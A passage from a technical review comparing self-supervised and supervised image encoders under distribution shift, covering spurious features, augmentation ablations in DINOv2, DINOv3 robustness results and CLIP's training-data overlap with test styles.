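|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, photograph | 51.3% → 86.1% | 50.6% → 79.9% | 50.7% → 51.5% |
| CdSprites, shape | 33.4% → 82.7% | 33.4% → 52.5% | 33.3% → 44.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 81.0% → 89.8% | 55.2% → 86.9% | 79.4% → 86.8% |
| Camelyon17, hospital predicts label | 76.8% → 80.9% | 65.1% → 83.1% | 67.5% → 73.4% |
| FMoW | 22.3% → 29.6% | 15.5% → 22.8% | 28.7% → 35.6% |
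| FMoW, region predicts label | 19.7% → 26.9% | 14.9% → 18.3% | 20.4% → 25.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, every method scores at chance with the original classifier. The digit and the photograph predict the training labels equally well, and the classifier relied on the easier feature. Retraining the classifier separates the methods by more than 30 points, because the view-matching encoders had kept the harder feature and the supervised encoder had mostly lost it. The advantage of learning without labels appears only when labels from the new environment are available for retraining.

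The ranking also changes on real images. Autoencoders go from last place to first on the Camelyon17 version with the strongest correlation. Shi and colleagues write that view-matching methods perform best under the most extreme shifts and beat supervised learning by 10 points on this dataset. In their table, however, autoencoders perform best, and view-matching methods beat supervised learning by 7.5 points. On the original FMoW, supervised learning stays ahead with either classifier.

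For a hospital with no labelled scans of its own, the relevant figures on the original Camelyon17 are 81.0% for view-matching and 79.4% for supervised learning. Individual methods vary by one to three points between runs, so the 1.6-point difference may be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues put more weight on a second measure, shift sensitivity, which is accuracy in the original environment minus the retrained classifier's accuracy in the new one. On FMoW it is 9.1 points for view-matching and 37.7 for supervised learning. They argue that accuracy in the original environment is therefore a more reliable guide for encoders trained without labels. But a model can also have low sensitivity because it is inaccurate in both environments, and one that guessed everywhere would score zero. The view-matching models start at only 38.7% and end at 29.6%, while the supervised model falls from 73.3% to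 35.6%.

The autoencoder results make it harder to attribute the robustness to invariance, because autoencoder losses never compare two views. The autoencoders still recover most of the photograph on MNIST-CIFAR and match or beat supervised learning on Camelyon17. Representing more of the image seems to be enough in those cases. On CdSprites, however, view-matching beats the autoencoders by 30 points. Standard augmentations normally change colour, which would push the view-matching encoders towards shape. Yet a classifier could still predict colour from all of their representations with 100% accuracy, so they learned shape without discarding colour, the spurious feature.

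### Spurious features that survive the augmentations

A small crop of a Waterbirds picture may show only the pond, so it could have come from a picture of a waterbird or of a landbird over water. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Views Can Be Deceiving* that such crops connect images that have the same background but different birds, and that contrastive training carries these connections into the representation.

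They describe the augmentations as a graph. Every possible view is a node, and the weight of the edge between two nodes is the probability that augmentation produces both views from one original image. Suppose there are equally many images of each combination of bird and background. Let $w_{\text{both}}$ be the weight between views that share bird and background, $w_{\text{bg}}$ the weight if they share only the background, $w_{\text{bird}}$ if they share only the bird, and $w_{\text{none}}$ if they share neither. A version of the contrastive loss that is easier to analyse then gives every image two coordinates, with sizes proportional to

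$$\text{background: } \sqrt{w_{\text{both}} + w_{\text{bg}} - w_{\text{bird}} - w_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{bird: } \sqrt{w_{\text{both}} - w_{\text{bg}} + w_{\text{bird}} - w_{\text{none}}}$$

If augmentation hides the bird more often than the background, $w_{\text{bg}}$ exceeds $w_{\text{bird}}$ and the background coordinate is larger. With weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, in the order above, the background coordinate has size 0.71 and the bird coordinate 0.55. When a classifier maximises its margin on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, it weights the two coordinates in the same proportion. For a waterbird over land, the bird contributes +0.30 and the background −0.50, so the classifier labels it a landbird.

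This example depends on the correlation in the labels. If the labelled images covered all four combinations equally, the classifier would give the background no weight, however large its coordinate. An encoder that could keep only one of the two features would be a more serious problem, because it would keep the background, and no choice of labels could recover the bird feature.

To measure the ties in real datasets, Hamidieh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish pairs of groups and tested them on augmented images. They used the error rate to estimate how often augmentation blurs the boundary between groups. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for groups that shared a background and 11.2% for groups that shared a type of bird. The first number was also larger on the three other datasets, though only slightly on MetaShift, a set of images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors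 (16.3% against 13.6%). A weakness of this measure is that two kinds of bird may be harder to tell apart than land and water even without augmentation.

They then trained SimSiam from scratch on each dataset, with its spurious correlation intact, and trained the linear classifier on a balanced set of labels. Their remedy, LateTVG, changes the encoder instead of the image. One view goes through the normal network and the other through a copy with the smallest weights in the last few layers set to zero, and the loss trains the network to match the two outputs. Hamidieh and colleagues expect this to help because pruning tends to damage what a network has learned about rare examples first, so the loss on those examples rises and they have more influence on training. LateTVG needs no group labels for training, although they used worst-group accuracy to choose its settings.

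The table gives worst-group accuracy. The LateTVG figures are averages over its five best settings, and the last column is for an encoder trained on ImageNet with SimSiam.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | SimSiam | With LateTVG | SimSiam trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 77.5% | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| Coloured digits | Colour | 80.7% | 77.2% | 86.4% |
| MetaShift | Indoors or outdoors | 42.3% | 60.3% | 69.5% |
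| CIFAR-10 with added lines | Colour of the lines | 43.4% | 54.6% | not reported |
| Waterbirds | Background | 48.3% | 51.9% | 79.3% |

(The paper's main results use the single best setting and look better, with 79.6% on MetaShift, for example. But on three of the datasets that worst-group accuracy is higher than the average accuracy printed beside it, which is impossible for one classifier.)

LateTVG helps on four of the five datasets. But on Waterbirds, plain SimSiam has an average accuracy of 50.7%, so the classifier is at chance on every group and reliance on the background can't be the main problem. The 48.3% can't be compared with the 24.9% worst-group accuracy with matched batches, because the classifier here was trained on balanced labels.

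Training on ImageNet helps more than LateTVG on every dataset with results for both. Hamidieh and colleagues expected this because ImageNet contains similar pictures. The ImageNet encoder was also a larger network on most of the datasets. Still, training on this broader collection of photographs added 31 points on Waterbirds without a new objective, while LateTVG added fewer than four.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested balanced training data, using the true group labels to resample the images before training SimSiam. When they repeated images from the rare groups until all groups were equally large, worst-group accuracy rose by 4.1 points on CelebA, barely changed on Waterbirds, and fell by 5.3 points on the coloured digits and 19.3 on CIFAR-10 with lines. Removing a correlation from the data therefore need not remove the spurious feature from the encoder. These results don't rule out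 a benefit from the matched batches of Qiang and colleagues, because a balanced dataset still yields batches with many different backgrounds, and SimSiam doesn't compare different images in any case.

Some of the variation comes from the classifier. On CelebA, penalising large weights in the linear classifier raised SimSiam's worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 77.5%, a bigger gain than LateTVG's. The choice of augmentations also matters. Hamidieh and colleagues left out SimSiam's random colour changes, which are the obvious intervention for the coloured digits.

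Their last test uses 15 ImageNet classes in which the background often indicates what the object is. Plain SimSiam classified 79.5% of the intact images correctly. It still classified 53.5% correctly after the researchers covered the whole box around the object, whereas guessing would give about 7%. This is direct evidence that standard augmentations leave the encoder with plenty of background information. With its strongest pruning, LateTVG lowered accuracy on the covered images to 42.4%, which Hamidieh and colleagues interpret as less reliance on the background. But accuracy on the intact images fell by the same 11 points, so the encoder may simply have become worse overall.

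### Separating invariance from extra training data

Recolouring an image during training adds a new picture to the training data and, if the other view has different colours, also rewards the encoder for ignoring colour. ReLIC's causal argument depends on the second effect. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, designed an experiment to separate the two effects.

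They used DINOv2, which several of them had helped to develop. Besides matching views, DINOv2 has a second loss, iBOT, which hides patches of a view and asks the network to predict the features that its slowly updated copy computes for them. Moutakanni and colleagues trained it in four ways:

- In the Original setup, each view gets its own crop, zoom, flip, colour change and blur.
- In the Shared setup, the views have different crops and zooms, but all views of an image get the same flip, colour change and blur.
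- Crop + Resize uses only random crops and zooms.
- Crop shrinks every photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and cuts out squares of 224 or 98 pixels, with no zoom.

In the Shared setup, the training data are as varied as in the Original setup, but the encoder doesn't have to ignore a greenish tint to match two views that both have it. The difference between Original and Shared therefore measures the benefit of enforced invariance, and the difference between Shared and Crop + Resize measures the benefit of more varied pictures.

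Sharing the augmentations lowered linear-evaluation accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points when the encoder trained on ImageNet (1.3 million images), by 1.0 with ImageNet-22k (about 14 million) and by 0.4 with LVD-142M (142 million). In earlier work, SimCLR lost 27.6 points and BYOL lost 13.1 when they trained on ImageNet with only crops and zooms. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mostly by enlarging the dataset, as in supervised learning, and that invariance is useful but not necessary.

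Besides having more data, the runs on the two larger datasets used five times as many training steps and different hyperparameters, and the gap also shrinks with longer training. Hyperparameters matter a great deal, since DINOv2 trained on ImageNet with only crops and zooms reached 49.6% with settings meant for large datasets and 78.7% with settings meant for ImageNet. Testing only the first settings would have made colour augmentation seem indispensable.

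The Shared setup also does not fully separate the effect of invariance from that of extra data. Moutakanni and colleagues compared the representations of 16 augmented versions of one image and found an average cosine similarity of 0.69 for Original, 0.64 for Shared and 0.58 for Crop + Resize. An encoder trained on recoloured pictures seems to become somewhat invariant to colour even when the loss does not reward this, so part of the benefit attributed to extra data may still come from invariance.

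Their results on LVD-142M include runs without iBOT and its masking, which leave only the loss that matches views:

| Setup | ImageNet, with iBOT | ImageNet, without iBOT | Species, with iBOT | Species, without iBOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 84.0% | 73.6% | 74.7% |
| Shared | 84.0% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Crop + Resize | 83.5% | 82.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Crop | 83.4% | 82.1% | 71.4% | 69.8% |

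On the species task, which uses iNaturalist 2018's plant and animal photographs, almost all of the benefit of the extra augmentations comes from variety, as Moutakanni and colleagues claim. On ImageNet without iBOT, however, variety adds nothing, and enforced invariance accounts for the whole 1.4-point benefit. That effect is still small, far below the double-digit losses that made augmentation look essential.

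Enforced invariance can hurt on unfamiliar kinds of images. With encoders trained on ImageNet-22k, Shared beat Original on five of six tests with satellite and medical images, by up to 2.3 points. Crop also beat Original on five of the six. Brightness and contrast carry diagnostic information in an X-ray, so invariance to them may discard useful information, as with the ripe tomatoes. This explanation fits the results on traffic signs less well, even though their colours carry meaning. Crop scored 85.1% on them and Original 80.3%, but Crop + Resize, which like Crop leaves colours unchanged, scored 76.3%.

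None of these experiments tests a finished classifier in a new environment. For the satellite and medical images, Moutakanni and colleagues trained new classifiers with labels from the new domain. Their only shifted version of ImageNet is ImageNetV2, which differs little from the original, and they didn't test renditions, sketches or ObjectNet. Ordinary photographs are a poor test of whether teaching an encoder to ignore colour helps. The experiment is strong evidence against the view that good features depend on designed invariances, but much weaker evidence about OOD robustness.

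### Cropping and masking as interventions

A defender of the causal account can reply that even the Crop setup intervenes on the image. A square of 98 pixels covers about 15% of the photograph, and the loss trains the encoder to represent it like a square that covers 77%. The encoder therefore has to ignore where the cow stands in the frame and which part of it is visible. Masking also hides parts of the object, as a fence in front of the cow would. Moutakanni and colleagues themselves count both cropping and masking as augmentations, and kept them because, unlike colour changes, they apply to almost any kind of data.

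The reply is correct, because every setup in the experiment uses some invariance, but it abandons much of ReLIC's account, in which somebody has to decide that colour is style and then vary it. A crop leaves colour unchanged, so the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues predicts that the encoder keeps it. A later classifier can then learn whether to use colour only from the labels.

When von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder on Causal3DIdent with crops alone, it kept only the background hue, yet DINOv2 reached 82.1% on ImageNet with crops alone and no masking. The difference probably comes from the data and the size of the network. Hue alone nearly identifies a rendered picture among a few thousand others, but many of DINOv2's 142 million photographs share the same colours. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also gave their encoder only eight outputs, so a shortcut such as hue could more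 easily displace information about the object.

### DINOv3 on renditions, sketches and ObjectNet

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled up this approach to 6.7 billion parameters. According to *PoseBench* (2026), the recipe is the same as in the earlier versions. They selected 1.7 billion images for balanced coverage from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts, then added images that resemble standard datasets and some of the datasets themselves. One training batch in ten consists entirely of ImageNet photographs.

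The loss for the main phase of training is

$$L = L_{\text{DINO}} + L_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{KoLeo}}$$

The first two terms are DINOv2's view-matching and masking losses. $L_{\text{KoLeo}}$ spreads the representations of different images apart, much like the entropy term in the content theorem. A later phase adds a term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network, which improves performance on tasks such as outlining objects. The loss has no separate invariance penalty like ReLIC's and does not use environments. Any invariance DINOv3 has comes from the data, the size of the network and the matching of views.

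Siméoni and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on the shifted sets. PEcore and SigLIP 2 learned from captioned images. The ImageNet-C column shows mean corruption error (lower is better).

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 69.7% | 31.2 |
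| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 78.6% | 30.0 |

ReLICv2 scored 23.9% on ImageNet-R, 9.9% on ImageNet-Sketch and 25.9% on ObjectNet. Its encoder had about 25 million parameters and was trained on 1.3 million images, so comparing it with the larger models doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. The invariance methods differed by one or two points on these tests, while larger networks trained on more data scored 50 to 70 points higher without an explicit invariance penalty.

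Size alone doesn't explain the gain. Web-DINO has about as many parameters as DINOv3 but scores 15.5 points lower on ImageNet-R. It uses DINOv2's approach on web images that weren't carefully selected. The two models differ in more than their data, but Siméoni and colleagues also compared datasets directly, using the same algorithm and a shorter training run. Accuracy on ObjectNet was 70.3% with unselected images and 72.8% with their final mixture. This 2.5-point gain is slightly larger than ReLICv2's gain over ReLIC on the same test.

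Information about environments may still help an encoder of this kind. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) continues training large pretrained encoders on images from a specific field and uses the metadata that came with the images. With SigLIP 2 on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, continued self-supervised training raised the OOD score (F1, which combines precision and recall) from 11.3 to 16.9, and adding the metadata raised it to 21.4. On FMoW, the same two steps raised worst-group accuracy from 30.0% to 35.1% and then to 36.8%. The gains with DINOv3 were similar. These shifts therefore remain hard even after pretraining on web images, and metadata about where the images came from improved results beyond what continued self-supervised training on the same images achieved.

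### Test styles in the training data

ImageNet-R is a fair test of generalisation for an encoder trained only on photographs. DINOv3, however, trained on public Instagram posts, which very likely include paintings, cartoons, toys and tattoos. If so, its encoder could already have learned what such renditions look like, and they are new only to the linear classifier, which learned from labelled photographs.

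Unlabelled drawings can help even though no loss term pairs a drawn cow with a photographed one. One possible explanation, based on the graph of Hamidieh and colleagues, is that chains of similar-looking images bring their representations together. A large collection contains many images between the two extremes, such as realistic paintings and heavily filtered photographs, and crops of neighbouring images can look alike. An encoder trained only on photographs lacks these intermediate images unless augmentation creates them.

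Two studies have measured the effect of such images on CLIP, which, unlike DINOv3, also trains on captions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorts web images into natural photographs and renditions. Renditions make up an estimated 7.9% to 13.9% of LAION-200M, a set of 200 million captioned images. That is about 16 to 28 million renditions, compared with 30,000 in ImageNet-R. CLIP did much worse on renditions when trained only on natural photographs than when trained on an equally large sample of the full collection. The gap appeared at every dataset size tested.

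The earlier *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) suggests a different conclusion. It removes from CLIP's training set the images that resemble the test images more closely than ImageNet's training photographs do. A model trained on the remaining images was still about 30 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch than one trained on a much smaller set that was equally similar to the test images. Near-copies of the test images therefore can't explain CLIP's success.

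The two results are compatible because the studies removed different images. A filter based on similarity to the test images discards a pencil sketch of a cow that looks like one in the test set, but it may leave a painting of a cow and a sketch of a chair. CLIP can then still learn how drawings relate to real objects. Removing all renditions prevents this and eliminates most of the apparent generalisation to new styles.

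The same argument applies less directly to ObjectNet. Web photographs also include many unusual angles and places, but neither study isolates their effect. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* trained CLIP on natural photographs only, and the same experiment is missing for DINOv3. It would show how much of DINOv3's 91.1% on ImageNet-R remains when the encoder is trained without other styles. Running it with and without colour augmentation would also test whether designed interventions become useful again once the data no longer contain the style being tested.
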